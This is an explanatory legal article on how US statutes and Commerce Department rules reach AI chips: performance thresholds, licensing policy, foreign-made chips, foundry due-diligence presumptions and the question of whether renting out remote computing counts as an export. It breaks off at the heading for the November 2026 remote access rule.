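# How Governments Decide Whether Existing Export Control and Economic Security Powers Cover AI Chips

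## The chips, the agencies and the laws involved

Export controls are rules that require a company to get government permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, and governments in Europe and Asia have had to decide whether their own laws let them do something similar. The relevant US laws are the main export statute, passed in 2018, the emergency powers statute, passed in 1977, and the import statute, passed in 1962. None of them contains the words "AI chip". An official who wants to restrict a chip therefore has to find an existing law that allows it or ask the legislature for a new one.

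### What an AI chip is, and why it is dual-use

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), designed by companies such as Nvidia and AMD. GPUs carry out a very large number of simple calculations at once, and training an AI model consists mostly of such calculations. In *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, says these processors provide the speed and computing power for both supercomputers and AI.

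The Commerce Control List, the US list of controlled civilian items, sorts items by classification number and has no entry named "AI chips". Number 3A090 covers high-performance chips, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on a calculation of its performance. Under the first version, from October 2022, an exporter multiplied the trillions of operations a chip could perform each second by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, so 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers gave a score of 4,800. The entry covered chips that reached both that score and a set speed for exchanging data with other chips. Companies complained that nobody had defined an "operation". In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is in charge of the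 list, agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It replaced the calculation with a measure called total processing performance, or TPP, which uses the same idea but has fixed rules for working it out.

A chip of this kind is "dual-use". The 2018 statute, now part of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, defines a dual-use item as one with civilian applications and also military, terrorism, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement-related ones. The definition depends on what people can do with the item, so a seller's peaceful intentions do not exempt a chip. BIS explained its military concerns when it first controlled the chips, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, to improve the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and to monitor its own citizens.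 One commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips made in China, which the controls would hardly affect. BIS agreed that this was true of some weapons, but held that hypersonic missiles and weapons-design supercomputers depend on advanced chips.

### Licences and the presumption of denial

A licence is the government's permission for a particular transaction or group of transactions. A licence requirement is the rule that makes this permission necessary, normally for specified acts involving specified items and destinations. For AI chips, the destinations that matter most are those in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The chip rules add Macau. Commerce may attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it. In February 2026, according to BIS's *News and Updates*, the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay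 about $252 million over unlicensed shipments worth about $126 million. The payment was the statutory maximum, twice the value of the goods.

Under a presumption of denial, officials reviewing a license application start from refusal, and the applicant has to persuade them otherwise. BIS made clear in October 2023 that it could still consider such applications case by case and approve them, but in practice the presumption discourages companies from applying. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau, and the agency expected about 100 more applications a year as a result.

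Exporters still needed a licence to ship an H200 to China after the January 2026 change, but BIS made one easier to get and changed the terms. To qualify for the easier review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave. A government can therefore substantially open or close a market without changing its list of controlled items.

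### The statutes and the agency

Nearly all of these rules are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act directs the president to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items subject to US jurisdiction, whether by Americans or foreigners. It also covers some activities of US persons anywhere in the world, such as work relating to missiles or to foreign military and intelligence services. Unlike the laws it replaced, ECRA has no expiry date.

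The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) turn that general mandate into rules exporters can follow. They contain the Commerce Control List, the licence requirements, the review standards and the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations that need a licence to receive listed goods. Before 2022 the United States limited China's access to advanced chips mainly by adding buyers such as the telecommunications company Huawei to the Entity List. The October 2022 rule added controls on the chips themselves.

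BIS writes and enforces the EAR, but ECRA requires Commerce to consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments. Separately, the State Department licenses munitions exports and the Treasury administers sanctions (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). Commerce controls AI chip exports because the chips are civilian products with military uses.

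The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president regulate foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. Presidents used it to keep the EAR in force when the previous export statute, from 1979, had lapsed. It also covers matters that export law does not, such as investment. President Biden relied on it in 2023 when he ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies.

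Under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, Commerce investigates whether imports of a product threaten national security. If they do, the president may adjust those imports, usually with a tariff. The law can also affect sales to China, as it does with the H200. Foreign factories make the chip, and the January 2026 export rule requires testing in the United States before export. The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that chips bound for China would presumably face a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States for testing. The tariff and the export rule took effect on the same day.

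### What ECRA is for

Congress began ECRA's operative part with a statement of policy, 50 U.S.C. § 4811. Under its last paragraph, the government may use the statute's powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" listed earlier in the section.

Under the first of those objectives, the United States is to use export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only as far as necessary for two ends. The first is to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US national security. The second is to further US foreign policy significantly or meet international obligations. The law's next paragraph lists more detailed purposes, including keeping items out of weapons proliferation, terrorism and threatening military programmes, preserving US military superiority, strengthening the US defence industry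 and protecting human rights. It also calls for controls to concentrate on "core technologies" capable of posing a serious threat.

Most of the argument over chips comes from two further instructions in section 4811. The first treats American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing as itself a matter of national security. The section says this leadership requires US companies to be competitive in world markets, so the government must keep evaluating how its controls affect them. The second favours controls that several countries apply together, through bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use goods. It describes unilateral controls on widely available items as generally less effective and limits them to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests.

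The chip controls began as a unilateral measure, as BIS acknowledged at the time. It committed to replacing them with multilateral controls if an international regime adopted any. It also tied them to particular concerns about China's military and its surveillance of citizens, which fits the statute's condition that unilateral controls serve specific interests. Several commenters cited section 4811 to argue that BIS was required to consult industry more and regularly review the damage to American firms. One warned that a country acting alone would alienate its allies and lose the lead it wanted to keep. BIS agreed to review the controls regularly and thought public input into its annual report to Congress might help, but it said trade concerns "cannot deter BIS from taking actions" to protect national security.

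Read strictly, the word "all" would forbid a control that helps security but hurts competitiveness. BIS has not read it that way, and doing so would be impractical because almost any export control prevents some sales. The looser reading gives the agency wide discretion. In 2023, BIS extended its controls but cited technological leadership as a reason to keep them narrow. In January 2026, it cited American leadership in AI as the reason for allowing H200 exports to China. Both positions are arguable under section 4811, which partly explains why opponents of a chip policy seldom win by citing the statute's aims.

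### The questions a legal office asks

Lawyers looking for legal authority for a restriction usually work through the steps in a fixed order, because a "no" at an early step makes the later steps under that statute unnecessary.

1. Is the thing covered? ECRA applies to an "item", meaning a commodity, software or technology. A boxed processor is plainly a commodity, but it must also meet the thresholds on the list if the list is the basis for control. After BIS controlled Nvidia's A100 and H100 in October 2022, the company cut the speed of the chip-to-chip connection from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. These were items under ECRA, but they fell below the threshold until BIS rewrote it a year later.

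2. Is the act covered? An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, and a reexport goes from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user inside one foreign country. If a data centre in Malaysia sells its servers to the firm next door, nothing crosses a border, yet BIS may require a licence. Renting out the servers' computing power fits these definitions much less easily, though BIS brought some of it under a licence requirement in November 2026.

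3. Is the person or place covered? Suppose a Chinese company opens a subsidiary in Singapore and orders AI chips for delivery there. The destination is not under an arms embargo, but since November 2023 the licence requirement has also applied to companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever they are. BIS reminded exporters of this in May 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

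4. Is the purpose allowed? Slowing a rival's weapons programme is squarely within section 4811. Shielding American manufacturers from cheap competition is another matter. When an industry association worried that China would respond to the chip controls by flooding the world with older types of chip, BIS answered that the problem lay outside its authorities.

5. Is the instrument allowed? ECRA lets Commerce list items, require licences, attach conditions and notify companies one by one. In April 2025 BIS used the last of these, known as an "is informed" letter, to tell Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The section of the U.S. Code that grants these powers ends with permission for any other necessary action "not otherwise prohibited by law". Other provisions can therefore rule an instrument out, and critics of the government's later demand for a share of H20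 revenue relied on one that bars fees for export licences.

6. Who can object, and when? BIS put the October 2022 rule into force first and invited comments afterwards. It received 43 responsive submissions on 78 topics and changed several provisions because of them, but for a year exporters worked under the original text. BIS's position is that ECRA allows it to issue controls without proposing them first. A company that dislikes the result can still apply for a licence, lobby Congress or try to sue.

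If the answer to any of the first five questions is no, the official has to change the target, the method or the statute. The choice of statute matters because the answers differ under each one. Section 232, for instance, does not depend on a definition of "export", while IEEPA's powers are available only after the president declares an emergency.

### US chip controls from 2022 to 2026

Most of the dates up to August 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service, and the later ones from BIS's announcements. In its 2026 announcements, BIS often uses "super intelligence" or "SI" chips for what were called AI chips in earlier documents.

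- October 2022: BIS puts AI chips on the control list and presumes denial for China.
- October 2023: BIS adopts TPP, catches the A800 and H800, and widens the list of countries.
- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system.
- April–May 2025: BIS restricts the H20, then says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
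- August 2025: BIS approves H20 sales to China on terms giving the government 15 percent.
- January 2026: BIS moves H200-class chips to case-by-case review; a 25 percent tariff begins.
- May 2026: BIS confirms that the rules follow Chinese-headquartered companies abroad.
- July 2026: BIS lets the UAE government and certain companies there receive AI chips licence-free.
- November 2026: BIS issues its remote access rule and formally ends the Diffusion Rule.

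## Which chips the law reaches, including chips made abroad

Almost all of these chip rules depend on one sentence of ECRA, section 4812(a)(1) of the U.S. Code (*Authority of the President*), which lets the president control "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". An AI chip easily counts as an item, but showing that it is subject to U.S. jurisdiction is harder because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips in question.

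### Why a new chip needs a rule and no statute

A processor is a commodity, its design files are technology, and the programs engineers use to design it are software, so ECRA covers all three as items. The definition of an item does not depend on a chip's speed or on whether it existed when Congress passed the act in 2018.

Section 4813 requires Commerce to "establish and maintain a list of items" and prohibit unauthorised exports of the items on it, according to the U.S. Code. Congress named no chips and set no technical thresholds, so BIS can add a chip or move a threshold by publishing a rule. The January 2026 rule on the H200 took effect on the day BIS published it.

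Companies cannot avoid a control by changing the form of the deal, because Section 4812(c) applies the same controls to a sale, a joint venture and a shipment between two branches of one company. Commerce must keep a process for checking whether comparable foreign products are available in large enough quantities to make a US control ineffective. That process could matter more as Chinese chips improve. But a finding of foreign availability would not by itself end the control, because the statute only calls for an assessment and "a mechanism to address that disparity".

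Unlike the general licensing power, the paragraph of section 4813 that authorizes "is informed" letters does not use the phrase "controlled items". This helps explain how BIS could restrict Nvidia's H20 by letter even though the chip was not on the control list.

### The entries for chips and computers

In the classification number 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. The 4 in 4A090 stands for computers. BIS created both entries in October 2022 and, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022), extended related entries to the software and technology for developing and producing the same products. Otherwise, a company that could not export a chip might have exported the instructions for making it.

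Entry 3A090 now has three main paragraphs. Paragraph .a covers the most powerful data centre chips, and .b covers weaker chips that are still useful for training large models. Paragraph .c, which BIS added in December 2024, covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data.

Some processors are classified under numbers other than 3A090 because they have features such as encryption, and exporters could have cited those numbers to avoid the AI chip controls. In October 2023, BIS closed this gap by adding paragraphs ending in ".z" to those entries for products that also meet the AI chip thresholds. A chip classified as an encryption product can therefore face the same licence requirement as one classified under 3A090.

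The basic licence requirement for these entries covers Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which list destinations that raise national security, missile or arms embargo concerns. It excludes destinations that also appear in groups A:5 or A:6, which are made up of allies and partners. A listed chip can therefore go to Germany without a licence.

### The separate route for emerging technologies

Another part of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. § 4817, requires the president to run a continuing interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The process must include a public comment period, and officials must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would work. Commerce must then control each technology identified, at a minimum by requiring a licence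 for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. The State Department must propose the same control to the relevant international regime.

When BIS asked the public in November 2018 which technologies might qualify as "emerging," it included "AI chipsets" among its examples. But it based the chip controls on its general power to list items for control. For the January 2026 rule, it cited sections 1753 and 1754 of ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4812 and 4813) as its authority.

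The text of section 4817 weighs against the possible objection that using the general power, which has no mandatory comment period, evades the procedure Congress designed for new technologies. The section excludes technologies that the law already classes as critical, including items on the Commerce Control List for "regional stability" reasons, and BIS lists 3A090 for regional stability. Under section 4817, Commerce also need not require a licence for finished products that an American company generally sells to its customers, which describes an Nvidia processor fairly well. Nothing in the section takes away the listing power in section 4813. The emerging technology route is better suited to know-how that no list yet covers, such as a new method of making transistors.

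### Calculating a chip's performance

The formula for total processing performance, or TPP, is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillions of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can theoretically perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of the computation in a neural network. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. The exporter adds the scores of all the chip's processing units and, if the score varies with bit length, uses the highest.

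Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. The regulation uses the figure without sparsity, which is half as large, or 989.5 trillion. Halving again to convert operations into multiply-accumulates gives 494.75 MacTOPS, so the H100's TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the same number. The H200 has the same TPP because it uses the same processor with larger and faster memory. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 74 MacTOPS, so its TPP is 2,368.

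A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. BIS introduced it in October 2023 so that a customer could not buy many small, efficient chips and combine them to match a large one. All three Nvidia processors have an area of about 814 square millimetres. The thresholds from October 2023 are:

- **3A090.a:** TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92.
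- **3A090.b:** TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2023 list | January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Within 3A090.a | Under both |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Within 3A090.a | Under both |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Outside both paragraphs | Under both |

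The H20 fell 32 TPP points short of 2,400, the level at which its density of 2.9 would have placed it in paragraph .b. Nvidia designed the chip for China after the 2023 rule, and the thresholds were precise enough to design around.

In 2023, BIS dropped the speed of chip-to-chip connections as a criterion (Mondaq, *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules*, 2023), so the controls now covered the A800 and H800. The new thresholds also covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming chip with a TPP of about 5,300.

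TPP does not measure memory, however. The H20 moves data to and from memory faster than the H100, and memory speed often limits how quickly a trained model can answer users' questions. Two chips with the same TPP, such as the H100 and H200, can therefore perform very differently. The separate entry for high-bandwidth memory does not solve this, because it covers memory sold by itself and generally excludes memory packaged with a processor.

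The January 2026 limits cover memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes a second) as well as TPP (21,000). AMD's MI325X, which BIS named as an example, has a TPP of 20,919, just under the limit. Nvidia's B200, at 36,000, is well over it. The limits matter less for the H20, since the list never required a licence for it.

BIS also limited the easier review to exports from the United States. Shipments to China from other countries remained subject to a presumption of denial. That presumption applies if Nvidia sends an H200 directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, but officials review the application case by case if the chip first goes to the United States for testing. Both shipments need an American licence, even though the first does not enter the United States.

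### How a chip made in Taiwan comes under US law

Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* lists four categories of goods subject to the EAR: everything exported from the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, foreign products containing more than a set share of US content, and some foreign products made with US technology or equipment. BIS has jurisdiction over all of these goods, but whether one needs a licence depends on the control list, the destination, the buyer and the use.

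A product can still count as US-origin after a good deal of work abroad. Applied Materials, whose penalty the previous section described, had moved the final production and testing of chipmaking machines to its subsidiary in South Korea. The company reasoned that the finished machines were Korean and that it could ship them to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC without a licence. According to Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*, BIS rejected the argument because production began in the United States and nearly all the parts came from there. The machines were therefore still US-origin, and the tests for foreign products did not apply.

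The Taiwanese company TSMC prints processor circuits on silicon in Taiwan, and a packaging company there may join the processor to memory from South Korea. Most such chips count as foreign-made even when an American company designed them. TSMC has also begun making chips in Arizona and could send some of them to Taiwan for packaging. The Applied Materials reasoning suggests that those chips would keep their US origin, but the Korean memory makes the comparison less exact, because the parts Applied Materials shipped to Korea came almost entirely from the United States.

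Under the "de minimis" rule, a foreign product with American parts is subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent for certain embargoed or sanctioned countries. Only content that would need a licence for the destination counts. For example, a $300,000 foreign-made server containing $240,000 of American-made AI chips has a US share of 80 percent, so it is subject to the EAR if the chips would need a licence for its destination. A $100,000 foreign-made medical scanner containing a $2,000 American chip would not be subject to the EAR under this test, because the US share is only 2 percent.

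This test works badly for the AI chips themselves. Their circuits, packaging and memory may all come from Asia. An American design adds much of the value, but for physical products the rule counts American parts and certain software sold with them, not the knowledge that went into the design. A processor designed by American engineers can therefore have almost no US content under this test.

The foreign direct product rule covers foreign products, including ones with no American parts, if they are the "direct product" of specified US technology or software. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* quotes the definition of a direct product as "the immediate product" made "directly by the use of technology or software". A chip also counts if a factory made it using essential equipment, which can include testing equipment, that is itself a direct product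 of US technology or software. Advanced chips easily meet this condition because Applied Materials and other American firms supply factories with tools for etching, coating and inspection.

Such a rule usually applies only to certain kinds of products, made with certain technology or equipment, and going to certain destinations or buyers. The United States has had a version of the rule since 1959. For about 60 years it applied mainly to sensitive products and attracted little public attention.

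### From Huawei to chipmaking machines

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could still make Huawei's chips in Taiwan because those chips were generally not subject to the EAR. In May 2020 BIS extended the direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with specified US tools or software, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies, so in August BIS extended the rule to foreign products made with such tools or software whenever Huawei was a party to the transaction.

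The Huawei version of the rule largely dropped the condition about the kind of product, so an ordinary component could need a licence because of who was buying it and what machine had made it. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling hard disk drives to Huawei after the change. Seagate could sell the same drives to most of the world without a licence, and BIS's case that the Huawei sales needed one depended on the equipment in Seagate's factories.

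In October 2022 BIS wrote a direct product rule for advanced computing that restored the condition about the product. The rule covers a foreign-made chip only if the chip meets the performance thresholds in 3A090, or belongs to a related entry, and is also a product of the specified US technology or equipment. The rule first applied to chips going to China. BIS added destinations in 2023 and made it worldwide in January 2025.

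BIS kept that worldwide scope in November 2026 when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. A listed chip made in Taiwan with US tools is subject to the EAR when it goes to France, even if that shipment needs no licence. If the French buyer later wants to send it to China, BIS already has jurisdiction. The chip also remains subject to the EAR when another company puts it into a foreign-made server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

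The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) created two more direct product rules, both for foreign-made machines that make chips. One covers a shorter list of machines going to countries under a US arms embargo or to Macau. The other covers a longer list, but only where certain companies on the Entity List are involved. BIS marked these companies with a "Footnote 5" designation, starting with 16.

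Both rules can cover a foreign machine because it contains a chip that is itself subject to US control. For some machines, BIS set the de minimis threshold at zero, so a single American chip could be enough. It also told exporters to presume that chipmaking machines contain chips subject to US control. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the new rules touch virtually every chipmaking machine in the world. Their effect is narrower than their jurisdiction, since BIS exempted exports from a group of countries including Japan and the Netherlands, home to the main foreign toolmakers.

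### Whether ECRA authorises this reach

The case for BIS starts with the text of section 4812, which covers foreign persons, reexports and in-country transfers. Reexports and in-country transfers take place abroad by definition, so Congress clearly meant to regulate some foreign conduct. Congress also knew of the older direct product rule in 2018 and kept the existing regulations in force. The No Technology for Terror Act, a 2024 law concerning Iran, takes its definition of "direct product" from the EAR and refers to the section of the regulations that contains the rule, which suggests that Congress considered the rule lawful.

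Opponents answer that "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" is a limit. On their reading, Congress gave the president control over items already within US jurisdiction, and the agency cannot enlarge that jurisdiction by writing a broader definition, because the phrase would then exclude nothing. They can also treat the 2024 act as evidence that Congress knows how to authorise a direct product rule in a particular case when it wants one.

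Past practice gives fairly good support for applying US export controls to AI chips made abroad. The 1979 export statute used the same jurisdictional phrase as ECRA, and US administrations had long read it to include some foreign products of US technology. When Congress repeated the phrase in ECRA, it arguably adopted that reading. But the older practice mostly concerned sensitive products, so it supports the 2022 chip rule much better than the Huawei rule, under which a hard drive can need a licence.

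Another objection comes from international law, under which states normally regulate conduct that occurs on their territory, is carried out by their own nationals, or has substantial effects at home. A sale by a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese company may not clearly fit any of these categories. European governments made a similar argument in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop foreign companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality that would give a state authority over whoever holds them abroad. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November.

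Under the *Charming Betsy* canon, named after an 1804 Supreme Court case, American courts should read an ambiguous statute in a way that does not breach international law. Opponents use the canon to argue that ECRA covers foreign transactions only when international law permits the United States to regulate them. Defenders reply that the canon applies only if the statute is ambiguous, and that ECRA's references to foreign persons and reexports make it less ambiguous than opponents suppose.

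Defenders can also invoke the "protective principle" of international law, under which a state may regulate certain foreign conduct directed against its security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) repeated the agency's concerns about weapons design and military planning, and argued that chips above the thresholds are extremely hard to make without US technology. Those claims give the United States a more specific security interest in an H100 than in a robot vacuum cleaner.

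But the principle traditionally covers acts such as espionage and counterfeiting a state's currency, and selling a commercial processor is quite different from either. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* observes that the 2022 controls applied to essentially commercial items several stages earlier in the supply chain than the usual subjects of export control. The government made its position more awkward in 2025, when it suspended a rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies owned by listed firms as part of a bargain in which China eased its limits on rare earth exports. Opponents take such bargains as evidence that the real purpose of the controls is economic leverage. Defenders can answer that a government may give up one security measure to obtain something else it needs for its security, such as rare earths, which are used in weapons.

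The objection is therefore weakest where BIS has identified both a dangerous product and a worrying destination, as it has for AI chips going to China. It is stronger where an ordinary product falls under US law only because of who is buying it. The difference may matter little to a foreign manufacturer. TSMC, for example, needs American machines, parts and customers, and if it defied BIS it would risk losing all of them before any court decided the dispute.

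### The foundry presumption

Jurisdiction over chips made abroad is of little use if the manufacturer does not know what it is making. TSMC is a foundry, which means it makes chips that other companies design. It may not learn how fast the finished chip will be, or it may send bare circuits to another firm for packaging. In 2024 the research company TechInsights found a TSMC-made circuit inside one of Huawei's AI processors. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order appeared to match that circuit.

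BIS had already issued a warning sign for foundries in 2023, requiring them to investigate any chip that would have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory before treating it as uncontrolled. In January 2025 BIS acknowledged that this test was inadequate. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could meet the 3A090 thresholds, customers could misstate performance, and contracts could prevent a foundry from inspecting the design file. A packaging company might also combine several modest circuits into a powerful product after they left the foundry.

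The January 2025 rule therefore changed what a foundry has to assume. BIS presumed that any "applicable advanced logic" chip was a data centre chip under 3A090.a. The category covers logic chips made with roughly 16-nanometre or more advanced processes, so it includes many phone and laptop processors. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* lists three ways to overcome the presumption:

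1. The chip's designer is on BIS's list of approved designers, or qualifies as an "authorised" one.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests to its characteristics.
3. A packaging company that BIS has approved does the work and makes the attestation.

The second and third routes depend mainly on transistor count. A finished chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors could pass, whereas an H100 has about 80 billion. BIS chose manufacturing process and transistor count as criteria because foundries and packagers can check them, while they often cannot check TPP. The initial lists had 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla, and 24 approved packaging companies.

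An authorised designer did not need prior vetting by BIS, but it had to be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, broadly the United States' allies and partners in export control. It could not have a parent company based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and it had to give the foundry information for quarterly reports to BIS. The rule originally required these designers to apply for approved status by April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) later extended the deadline to 31 December 2026, after which an applicant can remain authorised for 180 days.

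A designer whose chip really has a TPP of 1,000 could object that BIS is demanding a licence for something the thresholds exclude. BIS formally avoided that problem by writing the presumption into entry 3A090 as a note. It can also cite its section 4813 powers to require compliance measures and obtain information from foreign persons. Even so, a foundry that cannot use any of the three routes has to treat a weak chip as if it were a powerful one. BIS had to make further corrections to the same entry and published a correcting amendment within a month of the January rule.

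The November 2026 rule removed the two packaging routes for designers with a location or ultimate parent in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. According to the National Law Review, these designers generally have to be approved or authorised. A Malaysian start-up cannot qualify as authorised because Malaysia is outside the eligible country groups, but it can apply for approval.

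A company headquartered in China is ineligible for both, so the presumption seems close to conclusive for Chinese designers. The phone maker Xiaomi's XRing O1 processor, released in 2025, uses a 3-nanometre process and has 19 billion transistors. Under the original rule, a foundry or approved packager could have cleared a chip like it by attesting to the transistor count, but the foundry would now apparently have to treat it as a data centre chip, even though it is used in phones and tablets.

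BIS also now requires foundries and packaging companies to get a licence to send certain 3A090.a chips to any destination if the chips' designer is neither approved nor authorised. The January 2025 presumption had worked together with the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS soon stopped enforcing. The new requirement restores worldwide coverage only for those chips.

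Some affected companies are in friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, and expects immediate disruption for those without approved status. A chip designed by Israeli engineers, made by a Taiwanese foundry and bought by a German company can therefore need US permission, although none of the three countries is under a US arms embargo.

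## Whether renting out a chip's computing power is an export

The US government can control the shipment of an H200 from a Taiwanese factory to a data centre in Malaysia, because ECRA covers a chip's export, reexport and in-country transfer. ECRA does not cover everything people do with the chip afterwards. When a Chinese company rents the chip over the internet, the chip stays in the data centre. In 2009 BIS took the position that such rentals were a service outside its regulations. In November 2026 it began requiring licences for many of them.

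### Exports, releases and services

Under ECRA, exports include shipments out of the United States and the release or transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the latter a "deemed export" because the law treats the information as if it had gone to that person's country. Similarly, disclosing technology or source code in one foreign country to a national of another can be a reexport. An in-country transfer depends only on a change in an item's end use or end user.

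Under the EAR, technology or source code is "released" only when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or learns it through a spoken or written exchange. If an engineer in California explains to a Chinese colleague how to manufacture an H100, that can be a deemed export to China. Merely letting the colleague run a program on an H100 is not a deemed export, because the results do not reveal how the chip was designed or made.

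None of these definitions mentions a service. The law on arms exports covers "defense services" as well as defence articles, so Congress has known for decades how to control services as well as goods. When a data centre rents out processors, the customer sends in a program and data, the operator's machines run the program, and the results go back. The customer uses the processors without receiving them, much as a machine shop's customer gets finished parts but not the lathe.

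A rental may still involve items that the EAR can cover in the usual way, such as software the operator gives its customer to install or technical documents about the hardware. The operator may also hand over the servers themselves at the end of the contract, which is plainly a transfer. The hard cases are those in which the customer receives only computation.

### What BIS decided in 2009, 2011 and 2014

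BIS issued the first opinion in January 2009, in response to a company's question about grid and cloud computing, where customers run their work on someone else's machines. BIS concluded that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which quotes the opinion, explains that BIS reached this conclusion because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. BIS also treated the customer, rather than the provider, as the exporter of any controlled data the customer moved through the system.

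The 2011 opinion addressed whether a provider needed deemed export licences for foreign nationals who administered its servers, since they might be able to see customers' controlled technical data. BIS said the provider did not need them, because it was not the exporter of that data.

In 2014 BIS reaffirmed its 2009 position. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the agency's opinions also established that a company did not export software by hosting it on a US server and letting foreigners use it there, provided the users could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

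These opinions became the standard legal basis for selling cloud computing to foreign customers, but they settled less than the industry assumed. In an advisory opinion, BIS answers one company's question based on the facts that company supplies, and in 2009 those facts did not include hundreds of processors training a large AI model. The opinions also left in place the separate limits on what US persons may do to help foreign weapons programmes. Most importantly for AI chips, the opinions were about the company that provides the computing, and did not decide whether BIS could stop a manufacturer from shipping hardware to that company because of its likely customers.

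### How the rental business grew

Since November 2023, the licence requirement has covered chips sent outside China if they are "for" a company headquartered there. BIS did not expressly say whether a chip delivered to a Malaysian operator was "for" the Chinese company that would rent it, and exporters generally assumed that it was not. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, but a Chinese company had little reason to smuggle chips it could apparently rent legally.

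The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could already influence rentals through licence terms. Its January 2026 policy on the H200 made approval depend on the buyer in China screening its own customers, so that barred parties could not use the chips remotely. BIS could set this condition without deciding whether renting out computing power is an export, because the shipment itself needed a licence. But before November 2026 most shipments to Malaysia or Singapore did not need a licence, so BIS could not attach conditions to them.

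### The November 2026 rule

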